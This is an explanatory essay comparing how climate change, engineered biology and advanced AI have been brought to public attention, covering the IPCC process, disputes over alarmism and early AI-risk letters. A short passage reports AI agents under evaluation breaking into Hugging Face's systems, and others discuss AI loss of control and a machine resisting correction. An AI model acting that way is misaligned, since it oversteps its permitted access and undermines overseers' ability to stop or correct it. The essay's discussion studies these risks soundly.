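# Public warnings about AI and engineered biology, the example of climate change, and the dispute over alarm

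## The three risks and what it means to put them on the public agenda

A catastrophic risk is a danger that could kill or impoverish a large part of humanity. An existential risk is the extreme case, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers list climate change, engineered biology (the design or rebuilding of organisms and genetic material) and advanced artificial intelligence among such dangers, and in each field some of the most knowledgeable scientists have warned governments and the public. Climate change now has treaties, a standing scientific panel and a regular place in politics. The other two are not yet as established, and climate change is the obvious precedent for learning what to copy and what can go wrong.

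Writers use the terms "global catastrophe" and "existential risk" in different ways. *The Era of Global Risk* (Beard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an introduction to the field from a research centre at Cambridge, counts an event as a global catastrophe if it is a sudden disaster that governments and companies together cannot control, if it does significant harm on a global scale, or if critical global systems fail. Climate change fits the second and third criteria well but the first badly, since little about it is sudden. The editors also note that people often use "existential" for both extinction and the permanent loss of any desirable future without distinguishing the two. The second idea depends on a view of which futures are desirable. Someone can accept a warning of catastrophe without accepting a warning of extinction, and the evidence for a terrible pandemic is far better than the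 evidence for one that leaves no survivors.

### What experts fear

Burning coal, oil and gas adds heat-trapping carbon dioxide to the air. Climate scientists fear the heat will bring poor harvests, scarce water, rising seas, extreme summers and disease-carrying insects in new places. A committee of the US National Academies had listed all of these effects by 1983, according to *Risk Communication Strategies for the Very Worst of Cases* (Schoch-Spana, Hurtado and colleagues, 2019), a Johns Hopkins study of how scientists have warned the world about extreme dangers. In the preface to Beard and colleagues' book, the astronomer Martin Rees compares warming to a slow-motion version of COVID-19 that will hurt the poorest people in the poorest countries most. He thinks the consequences of warming could be worse than a pandemic's and might be irreversible.

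The fear about engineered biology is a man-made pandemic. A laboratory could alter a virus so that it spreads more easily and then let it escape, or a state or small group could build one as a weapon. Some of the groundwork exists. Schoch-Spana and colleagues cite experiments that identified mutations allowing H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, and a team that reconstructed horsepox virus from scratch. The same methods hold great promise for medicine, and they are getting cheaper and easier to obtain. AI may lower the barrier further. In 2025 several AI companies released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments initiated at a 2023 summit. It is hard to say how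 much the need for materials and equipment still holds novices back.

As of late 2026, AI systems can do original work at the highest level of mathematics. In November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and independent mathematicians verified it within a day, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Experts most fear that people will use systems this powerful for attacks and that the systems will escape human control.

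Expert judgement on loss of control shifted during 2026, though perhaps by less than the headlines suggest. In February the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues named three conditions for it in an assessment he chairs: an AI system must have the abilities to undermine human control, a tendency to use them that way, and a setting that gives it the chance. They concluded that current systems lacked the abilities, based on evidence up to December 2025. Then, over the summer, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a 40-member UN body, examined the case in a brief, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). Bengio, who also co-chairs the panel, said that all three conditions had now occurred together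 in a real system.

But the phrase means different things in the two documents. In February, "loss of control" meant that nobody is in control and that regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. In September, it meant that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. The second definition is much easier to meet, and people did stop these agents. The UN panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as a sign of safety either. Experts on the severe version still range from those who find human extinction plausible to those who think AI will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch problems in time.

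### How the three differ

Several differences between the risks bear directly on how anyone can talk about them.

| | Climate change | Engineered biology | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Measured warming, projected forward | Natural outbreaks and laboratory results; no known engineered pandemic | Measured abilities and real incidents; the catastrophe is a projection |
| Speed | Decades | Weeks or months after a release | Abilities grow several-fold a year; timing of any catastrophe unknown |
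| Cause | By-product of ordinary life | Accident or attack | Misuse, accident, or a system with goals nobody intended |
| Who profits from the activity | Fossil-fuel producers and the economies that run on their fuel | Medicine, biotechnology, research | AI developers, their investors and their users |
| What people have felt | Heat, storms and fires, hard to attribute singly | Natural pandemics, a few small attacks | Fraud, fake intimate images, early signs of lost junior work |

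Climate scientists can show an audience a rising trend. By 1981 the NASA scientist James Hansen and his colleagues could report 0.4 degrees Celsius of warming over the previous century, and the record of carbon dioxide in the air was already more than twenty years long. AI has a rising trend too. A Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns* (2026), gives the UN panel's estimate that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle doubles every four to seven months, or grows roughly threefold to eightfold a year. But this trend measures ability, and the case that ability could lead to disaster rests on models, laboratory studies and theory. Biology has no such trend to show. When Schoch-Spana and colleagues asked 44 experts what a global biological catastrophe would be, most thought first of natural plagues such as the 1918 influenza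 and the Black Death.

People can act too late on both slow and fast dangers. With a slow danger, they wait because nothing seems to be happening. One climate expert in the same study recalled growing up knowing that nuclear war might come the next day, and said that warming has never felt like that. With a fast danger, people may wait for proof and get it too late. The UN panel put this problem at the centre of its first report, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma" and include the opposite risk, that governments that act too early can lock in measures that do not work.

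Money also matters. Admitting the danger of an asteroid doesn't threaten anyone's business, and Schoch-Spana and colleagues make the same point about infectious disease. Admitting the danger of climate change threatened the fossil-fuel industry and whole economies that relied on it, and fossil-fuel companies paid for think tanks and lobbying to cast doubt on the science. AI looks more like climate change in this respect, since companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. AI also has a complication of its own, because much of the evidence about dangerous abilities comes from developers' own tests, and developers have commercial reasons to withhold information.

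The possibility of deliberate misuse also makes detailed public warnings riskier in biology than in climate science. A biologist who describes a danger in detail may show an attacker how to cause it. True information whose spread could cause harm is called an information hazard.

People are already familiar with real harms from AI, such as fraud and damage to children, but these harms do not resemble a small-scale loss of control over AI in the way that a hot summer resembles a hotter world.

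### How a problem reaches the agenda

Concern about an issue differs from its salience, which is how high people rank it among all issues. A woman can tell a pollster that climate change worries her a great deal and still name prices as the country's most important problem. Dangers that seem distant can easily cause concern without ranking high. One expert in the Johns Hopkins study said, roughly, that poorer countries respond to the threat of global biological catastrophe by pointing out that their children are dying of malaria and tuberculosis now. People who say this rank other problems higher, without denying that an engineered plague would be terrible.

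Framing, the choice of which aspects of a problem to stress, can move an issue up or down the public agenda. The first scientists to propose that carbon dioxide would warm the planet mostly expected benign results, and *The conquering of climate* contrasts their tone with the later talk of danger and catastrophe. The theory of nuclear winter held that smoke from burning cities would darken and cool the whole Earth, so campaigners could describe a nuclear war by its firestorms or by the famine that would follow. At the United Nations in 1989, delegates from countries far from any target were shaken to learn that a war between the superpowers could ruin them too. A medical campaigner thought that ordinary people reacted more strongly to the firestorm than to the famine. Developments in AI are framed within days. Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reported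 that some wondered whether the Riemann proof was the beginning of superintelligence, and Williams asked whether it was a canary in the coal mine.

Agenda-setting is the process by which a few of the many problems that deserve officials' attention come to receive it. Time and money are limited and politics keeps shifting, so each problem has to compete with the others and overcome indifference. Rees argues that politicians have little reason to act on threats that will probably arrive after they leave office, unless voters press them to. A focusing event, a sudden and visible incident that draws public and official attention, can also give them a reason to act overnight. One bioterrorism specialist struggled to get appointments with senior congressional staff until the attacks of 11 September 2001. Members of Congress began contacting him the next day.

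Experts can also get a risk onto the agenda less publicly, by advising officials. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening essay of an issue of the journal *International Organization*, described how a network of recognised specialists, which he called an epistemic community, can steer governments on a technical matter. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a policy project. Officials who do not understand a problem, such as damage to an invisible ozone layer, need somebody to interpret it. They turn to the specialists, delegate work to them and eventually give them posts, which makes the specialists' view part of how the government thinks. Haas did not claim that this influence overrides political power. One study in the same issue, on the economic settlement after the Second World War, found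 that expert agreement was possible only in areas removed from political conflict.

Climate science meets these four criteria for an epistemic community, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is its official voice. Biology had only the beginnings of such a community in 2019, when Schoch-Spana and colleagues found no shared definition of the danger even among people who worked on it. AI is an odd case because it has eminent specialists and, by 2026, two international panels, but the specialists disagree about whether the worst outcome is possible, which is a disagreement about causes.

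### Alarming and alarmist

An alarming message stresses how large and how near a harm is. "AI could kill everyone within ten years" is alarming whether it is true or false. To call a message alarmist is to say that it is stronger than the evidence supports. Readers can tell whether a message is alarming just by reading it, but they need to know the science to judge whether it is alarmist.

Risbey (2008), in *The new climate discourse*, tried to settle whether climate warnings were alarmist by asking whether the words "catastrophic", "rapid", "urgent", "irreversible", "chaotic" and "worse than previously thought", in their usual senses, were consistent with the science, inconsistent with it, or ambiguous. On balance he judged them consistent. The method is sensible, but, as Risbey grants, the words are vague, and a vague word is easier to reconcile with the evidence than a number. He also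 traced the dispute over urgency to a specific scientific question, how fast ice sheets break up under sustained warming. The dispute about AI has no equivalent question. Researchers can measure what current systems do, but much of the argument concerns systems that do not exist yet, so the charge of alarmism is harder to prove or refute.

A message can also mislead even when every statement in it is accurate. In 1983, one of the first papers on nuclear winter used a 5,000-megaton war as its reference case. Another used 10,000 megatons because its authors wanted to impress on decision-makers how serious the long-term effects would be. Each paper could be right about its own scenario, but fellow scientists called the choice of scenario manipulative and thought it damaged the credibility of the work.

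An accusation of alarmism proves little, since people make it whenever the stakes are political. Nerlich (2013) observes that talk of "alarmism" appeared alongside the warnings about climate as soon as the science became political, which historians usually date to 1988. Scientists can also err in the other direction, though there is no equally familiar word for that mistake. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2012) argue that the professional norm of restraint pulls many researchers towards less surprising and less alarming conclusions.

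### The case for alarm and the case against

People who defend alarm make two claims, and it is possible to accept one without the other. The first is that if the danger is large and near, describing it calmly is inaccurate. The second is that people put off acting on dangers that seem rare, distant or somebody else's, and only alarm will make them act in time. Nuclear winter is an example that favours the second claim. Mikhail Gorbachev told Ronald Reagan in 1988 that the theory had influenced his decisions on nuclear weapons. But a statesman's account of his own motives is weak evidence, and a large disarmament movement was already pushing in the same direction.

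Critics answer that alarm does damage. It may paralyse people, who stop thinking about a problem that feels too big for them. It may discredit forecasters, because people are less likely to listen to them again after a forecast fails or merely looks exaggerated. And it may polarise. Nuclear winter became so closely tied to the astronomer Carl Sagan, its best-known advocate and an open opponent of nuclear weapons, that some people distrusted the science because of him. Schoch-Spana and colleagues mostly agree with the critics and advise against leading with worst cases. They cite studies in which frightening messages about climate left people fatalistic, but their own historical evidence is 20 interviews with people who had issued warnings. Those people cannot know what would have happened if they had tried a different approach.

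The two camps are closer than they sound, because few critics want a warning with no fear in it. One of the bioterrorism experts described his method as "hurt 'em and heal 'em", which begins with the hurt. Critics mainly object to fear appeals, messages meant to change behaviour by describing a threat, that leave out efficacy. Efficacy is the belief that a response would work and that one is able to carry it out, and both beliefs matter. The climate experts in the Johns Hopkins study mention recycling as a practical step that makes the problem easier to face. Anyone can recycle, but it does little about fossil fuels. For AI it is hard to name even a step like that for an ordinary person, and the advice to attach a remedy is not much help if no honest one is available.

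Evidence about how audiences respond to alarm can settle only part of the dispute. Even if alarm backfires, a scientist who believes that the danger is real and near would still have to choose between saying so and saying something milder that works better.

### Dates

The main events for climate change are the first World Climate Conference (1979), Hansen's testimony to the US Congress and the founding of the IPCC (both 1988), the UN climate convention (1992) and the Paris Agreement (2015). For biology they are the Biological Weapons Convention (1972), the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (1975), the anthrax letters in the United States (2001) and a US pause in funding for certain experiments that make viruses more dangerous (2014 to 2017). In the middle of the twentieth century, Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener worried that machines might escape human control, but the public effort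 on AI began around 2014. Its official landmarks are the Bletchley Park summit (November 2023), the first International AI Safety Report (January 2025), the General Assembly resolution that set up the UN panel (August 2025), and the panel's preliminary report (July 2026) and first brief (September 2026).

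## How climate change became a permanent subject of government

In 1979 the White House science office asked the US National Academy of Sciences how far to trust predictions that carbon dioxide would warm the planet. Nine scientists led by the meteorologist Jule Charney spent five days on the question at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They estimated the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, because they did not feel competent to predict how much fuel people would burn. *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, their report, put that warming near 3 degrees Celsius, give or take 1.5. The IPCC's best estimate in 2021 was also 3 degrees.

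Temperature records going back to the 1880s did not yet show a definite trend, according to the National Academies' *Building the Foundation of Climate Science*, so Charney's group based its case on physics and primitive computer models. The group searched for a neglected effect that might cancel the warming and found none. It also found that the oceans could delay noticeable warming by absorbing heat for decades, and that by the time anybody noticed it, a good deal more would be unavoidable. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board responsible for the study, wrote in the foreword that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

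### From Villach to Paris

Scientists from 29 countries met in Villach, Austria, in October 1985. Veerabhadran Ramanathan had just calculated that methane and other trace gases contributed about as much to warming as carbon dioxide. Schoch-Spana and colleagues explain that this meant warming could arrive twice as fast as expected. The scientists at Villach attended as individuals, not as government representatives, and they urged politicians to start work on policy. Officials in Washington were wary of leaving the subject to independent scientists and preferred a panel on which governments would be represented.

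On 23 June 1988, during a drought and a heatwave, James Hansen told a US Senate committee that the greenhouse effect was already changing the climate. He had made much of this case in his 1981 paper. He said he was 99 per cent sure the warming was not a natural fluctuation, though he did not blame the drought on it. Newspaper coverage soared, then fell after the summer, but other people were ready to use the opportunity. Within days, a conference in Toronto called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by a fifth by 2005, and in November the IPCC met for the first time, under two UN agencies.

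The panel's first report, in 1990, helped lead to the UN climate convention of 1992. Governments that joined the convention promised to prevent dangerous interference with the climate, but rich countries accepted only a loose aim of returning to their 1990 emissions. The member governments also agreed to keep meeting, and they have held a conference every year since 1995 except 2020. These regular meetings did more than any single speech to make climate change a permanent subject of government.

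The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 bound rich countries to cut emissions to about 5 per cent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012. The US Senate had already voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that hurt the American economy or spared developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. At Copenhagen in 2009 governments tried and failed to agree on a successor that would bind every country, partly because China refused binding targets. In Paris in 2015 they stopped trying to impose cuts. The Paris Agreement requires each government to write its own pledge, revise it every five years and join the others in reviewing collective progress in a "global stocktake", but it does not make the size of the pledges binding.

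### How the IPCC makes a report

The IPCC assesses published research and does none of its own. Governments and observer organisations nominate experts as authors, and the Bureau, a board of scientists elected by governments, chooses among them. According to a fact sheet (IPCC, 2024), the selection takes account of expertise and seeks a mix of regions, men and women, and new and experienced authors, so that no group of countries can bias the result. For the seventh assessment, now in progress, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 experts from 111 countries out of 3,771 nominees. Just over half come from developing countries and economies in transition. All the authors volunteer their time.

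The authors write a first draft, and any expert who registers may comment on it. A second draft, with a draft summary, goes to both experts and governments. Governments then comment in writing once more on the summary. The authors have to answer every comment on the first two drafts in writing, and the panel eventually publishes the drafts, comments and answers. The process is tedious, but critics can hardly claim afterwards that they were ignored. For the sixth assessment, the IPCC (2024) counted 206,478 comments.

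IPCC authors must also say how sure they are, using terms with fixed meanings. The *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave each likelihood term a range of probabilities.

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
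| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so a "very likely" finding is also "likely", and a "likely" finding can have a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Confidence is rated on a separate five-step scale, from very low to very high. It reflects how good the evidence is and how far experts agree, and does not correspond to a probability.

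Because groups of experts tend to converge on one view and become too sure of it, Mastrandrea and colleagues suggested that each author write down a private estimate before the discussion starts. They also encouraged authors to report improbable outcomes, because a small chance of a vast and irreversible change can matter a great deal to a government. Readers may still interpret a word like "unlikely" differently depending on how bad the outcome would be. Janzwood (2020), in *Confident, likely, or both?*, reports criticism that the fifth assessment applied such terms inconsistently, and notes that the panel had not updated its rules since 2010.

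In the final step, delegates from the member governments approve the Summary for Policymakers line by line, with the authors in the room, until they agree on every sentence. They accept the report's long chapters as a whole (IPCC, 2024). Governments may propose amendments to the summary, but the authors decide whether these are scientifically correct, according to Climate Service Center Germany's *IPCC AR6 made easy*.

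This keeps false sentences out of the summary, but true ones can still be omitted. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text* recounts that in the 2023 session, Finland tried to have the summary name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change. Saudi Arabia objected, and the line did not appear. Such omissions matter because few politicians read the chapters. *The Politics of Approval*, a scholarly account of these sessions, describes how sentences from the summary end up in ministers' speeches, press coverage and treaty negotiations.

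### What the governments' approval buys, and what it costs

In 2021 the IPCC's member governments, including oil exporters, approved a sentence stating that human influence has unequivocally warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. Their approval makes it hard for their delegates to dispute the science at the next treaty conference, which is the main benefit of the procedure. But a government can still leave, and in January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from both the IPCC and the climate convention.

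This arrangement also makes the panel slow, because a few governments can hold up the rest. Governments have failed at six meetings in a row to agree on when to publish the three main volumes of the seventh assessment, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) reports. One camp wants all three in time for the second global stocktake, which ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the volumes on impacts and on cutting emissions after the stocktake. A climate envoy from a Pacific island state called the delay a "travesty". An argument for the later dates is that the panel chose its authors only in August 2025, so the fast schedule leaves them less than three years, which is unprecedented (Bomzan, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, 2026).

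The October meeting in Addis Ababa ended without a timetable or a budget. On 4 December governments agreed a budget for 2027 and put off talks on the timetable until March, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the volume on physical science, called the panel's upbeat press release "misleading" and said work would continue "under very difficult conditions".

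The reports also seem to err on the mild side. *Climate change prediction*, by Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, compares past IPCC projections with what happened. In 2001 the panel projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year from 1993 to 2006. Frozen Arctic ground holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere, and as of 2009 none of the panel's projections accounted for the carbon that thawing might release. But the 1990 report projected more warming than occurred, and on hurricanes the panel drew a slightly stronger conclusion than a separate group of ten specialists.

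Brysse and colleagues blame the scientific norm of restraint. A writer at RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, was unconvinced and thought their examples showed a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning. That preference can also make the projection in a summary too low, because a process that nobody can yet model adds nothing to the total.

### Doubt and party in the United States

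Some of the early doubts were honest. One climate expert told Schoch-Spana and colleagues that you "really had to push the model" to make it reproduce even the present climate, which gave reason to doubt its forecasts. Solar activity had followed temperature closely enough that scientists had to consider the sun a serious possible cause, until solar activity declined after the 1970s and the temperature kept rising. Many also expected clouds to cancel much of the warming, but later research suggests they may add to it.

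Organised efforts to spread doubt kept such arguments in circulation after the evidence no longer supported them. Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright examined 224 publications by conservative US think tanks from 1990 to 1997 and found that 159 tried to discredit the case for climate change. Scientists' credentials helped these efforts. The meteorologist Richard Lindzen, whom Charney had thanked for helpful comments in 1979, later published articles stressing uncertainty through the Cato Institute, a think tank that received more than $100,000 from oil companies.

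Opponents also used scientists' candour against them. The climatologist Stephen Schneider described a "double ethical bind" in which scientists owe the public every caveat but need scary scenarios and simple statements to get its attention. Critics still quote the part about scary scenarios but usually leave out the end, where he hoped that scientists could be both effective and honest. Brysse and colleagues suspect that fear of being attacked this way makes other scientists more cautious in their predictions.

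Writers disagree about how much organised doubt delayed climate policy. Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway made such doubt famous in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010). Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty* criticises them for treating industry campaigns as the central obstacle and for casting talk of uncertainty as a kind of denial. Environmentalists used to argue that uncertainty was itself a reason to act, as people insure a house without knowing that it will burn. The criticism about industry campaigns is partly right, since Germany and Japan had much less organised denial than the United States and still burned coal for decades. But the campaigns only needed to block action in the US Senate, and they had considerable success there.

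The party division over climate change came later than many people assume. The elder George Bush campaigned in 1988 on fighting the greenhouse effect and signed the 1992 climate convention. In 1997 Gallup found that about half of Republicans and half of Democrats thought the effects of global warming had begun. By 2008 about three-quarters of Democrats thought so, compared with about two-fifths of Republicans. The psychologist Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the Clinton White House campaigned for a climate treaty in late 1997. Overall opinion barely changed, but supporters of the two parties moved apart. People seem to have judged the issue by who was speaking, which is a reason to doubt that better explanations would settle it.

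### A film and a school strike

*An Inconvenient Truth*, a documentary about Al Gore's lectures on warming, opened in May 2006. It won an Oscar, and in 2007 Gore shared the Nobel Peace Prize with the IPCC. The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried "a great deal" about warming rose from 26 per cent in 2004 to 41 per cent in March 2007, but it had already reached 36 per cent in March 2006, two months before the film opened. By 2011, after a recession and a bitter fight in Congress over a bill to cap emissions, it had fallen to 25 per cent.

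The economist Grant Jacobsen isolated the film's effect more clearly by comparing areas within ten miles of a cinema showing it with areas further away. In the two months after the film's release, purchases of voluntary carbon offsets rose by 50 per cent in the nearer areas relative to the others. He found little sign that these customers bought offsets again a year later.

Greta Thunberg began her school strike outside the Swedish parliament in August 2018. By the organisers' count, several million people worldwide had joined strikes by September 2019. In Germany, the Greens nearly doubled their share of the vote at the 2019 European election, to 20.5 per cent. Britain wrote a target of net-zero emissions into law that June, and the European Commission announced its Green Deal in December. Europe had also just had a summer of severe heat and drought, so the strikes cannot account for all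 of these changes. In the United States, the share of people who told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming was 45 per cent in 2017 and 46 per cent in 2020, so the strikes had no visible effect on opinion there.

The strikes held public attention longer than the film had. *Notes from the other existential risk*, a 2026 essay by a longtime climate campaigner, argues that the climate cause had lacked for years a movement strong enough to press governments. According to the essay, this began to change when schoolchildren, divestment campaigners and a group of elderly Swiss women who brought a lawsuit took up the issue.

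### The quarrel over doom

In July 2017 the journalist David Wallace-Wells published *The Uninhabitable Earth*, an essay in *New York* magazine on what warming might do if people carried on as they were. He described lethal heat, famine and war, drawing heavily on the worst projections. The essay became the most-read article in the magazine's history. The climatologist Michael Mann objected that Wallace-Wells had some of the science wrong, especially the threat of a sudden release of methane from frozen ground. He also thought that readers who believe it is too late will stop trying to limit warming. Wallace-Wells replied that far more people were complacent than fatalistic, and that scientists had been too reluctant to discuss the worst cases.

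Later evidence was mixed on whether gloom makes people give up. According to Scientific American's *Beyond the Doom and Gloom, Here's How to Stimulate Climate Action*, an experiment in 63 countries found that gloomy messages made people more willing to share information about climate change but less willing to put effort into planting trees.

Schoch-Spana and colleagues interviewed their six climate experts in April and May 2018, when this argument was still recent. Most of the advice they heard supported Mann's position. One expert warned against "scaring the hell out of people". Another always began talks with the danger and ended by explaining that it was not too late. An expert complained of "social remoteness", meaning that the worst harm falls on poor and distant people, and recommended talking about "pocketbook backyard issues" such as forest fires and dying coral reefs, and what they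 cost.

All this is plausible, but six people are very few. The researchers found some of them through others' recommendations, so they may well have shared a view to begin with.

The next dispute began with an IPCC report in October 2018, which found that holding warming to 1.5 degrees would require carbon dioxide emissions to fall by about 45 per cent from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. Newspapers turned this into "12 years" to prevent catastrophe. In January 2019 the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez spoke of young people's fear that the world would end in 12 years, and later said that nobody should have taken the remark literally. Myles Allen, one of the report's authors, publicly asked campaigners to stop using the figure as a deadline for the planet. The report described what it would take to meet one target. Missing that target makes the damage gradually worse,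 and nothing in the report implied a sudden shift from safety to catastrophe in 2030.

According to *Notes from the other existential risk*, campaigners had let people see 1.5 degrees of warming as a cliff edge, although the science pointed to many separate thresholds at different temperatures. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5 degrees, campaigners had to explain that all was not lost. They fell back on the slogan that every fraction of a degree matters, which would have been a more accurate message from the start.

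Bill Gates reopened the argument with a memo on 28 October 2025, shortly before the UN climate conference in Brazil. He wrote that climate change was serious and would hurt the poorest most, but would not end humanity. He thought a "doomsday" outlook had led campaigners to focus too much on near-term emissions and too little on health, farming and prosperity in poor countries. Trump said Gates had admitted he was wrong about the "hoax", and Gates called that a gigantic misreading. Mann thought Gates had things backwards and was trusting technology to rescue people from a problem they still had to stop causing. The economist Jeffrey Sachs saw no reason to choose between tackling poverty and tackling climate change, since the world could afford to do both.

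Gates had good grounds for rejecting the idea that climate change would cause human extinction, since no IPCC report predicts it. His case for adaptation also had historical support. Gore called faith in adaptation a kind of laziness in 1992 and did not change his mind until 2008. Gates's argument was weakest on the trade-off between vaccines and emissions cuts. Money for vaccines need not come out of the budget for cutting emissions, and Gates did not show that doomsday talk, rather than indifference, had left poor countries short of vaccine funding.

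### Where climate policy stands, and what got it there

By 2026 the United States was out of the Paris Agreement for the second time, and Congress had ended much of its support for wind and solar power. China makes more than 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and installs more renewable capacity than all other countries combined, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*. It is also by far the largest emitter. In late 2025 the UN Environment Programme expected about 2.8 degrees of warming this century under current policies, down from the 3 to 3.5 degrees expected when governments met in Paris ten years earlier.

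Public concern about climate change is broad but not very deep. Peter Andre and colleagues found in surveys from 2021 and 2022 that 89 per cent of people across 125 countries wanted their governments to do more about warming. But when the Pew Research Center asked Americans in early 2024 about 20 possible priorities for the president and Congress, only 36 per cent called climate change a top priority, putting it near the bottom of the list. The figure was 59 per cent among Democrats and 12 per cent among Republicans.

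The timing of the progress since Paris fits falling clean energy prices better than it fits the warnings. Between 1990 and 2010, when scientists had governments' attention and the treaties were taking shape, global fossil fuel emissions rose by nearly half. The larger change after that was in prices. According to the International Renewable Energy Agency, electricity from new solar plants cost about 90 per cent less in 2024 than in 2010, and electricity from onshore wind cost about 70 per cent less. Wallace-Wells himself wrote in 2022 that the worst futures had become much less likely, and he gave cheap clean energy much of the credit.

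Warnings were partly responsible for the fall in solar prices, however. Panels get roughly a fifth cheaper each time the total number made doubles, but somebody had to buy the expensive early ones. From 2000 a German law guaranteed high prices for solar power, and German orders for panels helped Chinese manufacturers expand. The politicians behind the law were worried about the climate, but they also wanted to replace nuclear power, which Chernobyl had made unpopular. Japan had funded solar research since the oil shock of 1973, and China backed its factories mostly for exports and energy security.

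Nobody can measure exactly how much warnings and falling prices each contributed, but warnings probably produced the treaties, the targets and many of the early subsidies, while falling prices probably account for most of the drop in projected warming since. The results that depend on price also look more durable. A president can leave the Paris Agreement with a signature, but Texas, whose leaders have little enthusiasm for climate policy, still produces more wind power than any other state because it is profitable. Neither engineered biology nor AI has an obvious counterpart to the solar panel, a product that people buy because it is cheap and that also reduces the danger.

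## How AI researchers took their warnings to the public

Climate scientists have had an official panel since 1988. AI researchers had nothing like it until the 2020s, so those who wanted to warn the public did so in their own names, first in essays and books and later in statements that many people signed.

An expert statement relies on the reputations of its signatories. Typically a small non-profit drafts a short text, shows it privately to a few famous specialists, and uses their names to attract others before publishing it. Every extra claim or demand gives somebody a reason not to sign, so the drafters have to give up some precision to gain support. The finished text usually contains no evidence. Outsiders learn from it who is worried, and specialists can too, since each may have kept quiet because they believed few colleagues agreed. Drafters call this "common knowledge", meaning that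 people know that others are worried and know that the others know it too.

### Essays, a research centre and a mild letter

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* in *Wired* magazine. He feared that the products of genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics would be able to copy themselves, and that small groups could use them to kill on a scale once possible only for states. He proposed "relinquishment", or giving up whole lines of research. Technologists argued about the essay for years, but no government adopted his proposal. Joy was asking scientists to forgo medicines and machines that already looked achievable because of dangers nobody had yet observed.

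Martin Rees gave a similar warning in *Our Final Century* (2003). He gave civilisation roughly even odds of surviving the twenty-first century and asked for more care with dangerous research, especially in biology. Rees has often said that he put a question mark after the title, that his British publisher removed it, and that his American publisher changed the title to *Our Final Hour*.

In 2012 Rees founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype. The founders had no single demand, but the centre gave the subject salaried researchers and a base at a respected university. Some newspapers presented it as a place for studying killer robots. In his preface to the book by Beard and colleagues, which marks the centre's tenth anniversary, Rees gives his view as a founder that it has gained traction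 with policymakers. He also urges scientists to work with campaign groups, write for the public and recruit "charismatic individuals" to amplify their message.

In May 2014, Stephen Hawking and three other scientists used the release of *Transcendence*, a film about a superhuman machine, to publish an article in *The Independent*. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and possibly the last, and complained that hardly anyone outside a few small institutes was studying how to avoid the danger. Hawking was not an AI specialist, but his fame drew worldwide attention to the article. One of his co-authors, Stuart Russell, had co-written the standard AI textbook. That summer the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a dense book in which he argued that a machine far smarter than people might pursue a goal nobody intended and resist correction.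 It became a bestseller, and Elon Musk recommended it to his followers, saying AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

The first big open letter, in January 2015, was much milder than any of this. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit co-founded by Tallinn, published it after a conference in Puerto Rico. The letter called AI's potential benefits huge, asked for research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and did not mention extinction. Thousands of people signed it, including Hawking, Musk, the heads of the AI company DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, who ran Facebook's AI laboratory and later became the best-known sceptic about the risk of extinction. Musk gave the institute $10 million, and that year it funded 37 research projects. No later statement got what it asked for so directly, but this letter asked for research, which a single rich signatory could fund.

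### Two appeals in the spring of 2023

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable public model. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 1,000 people signed early on (Goudarzi, 2023), including Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, Russell and Yoshua Bengio. The first lists also included forged names, LeCun's among them. The number of signatories later passed 30,000, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*

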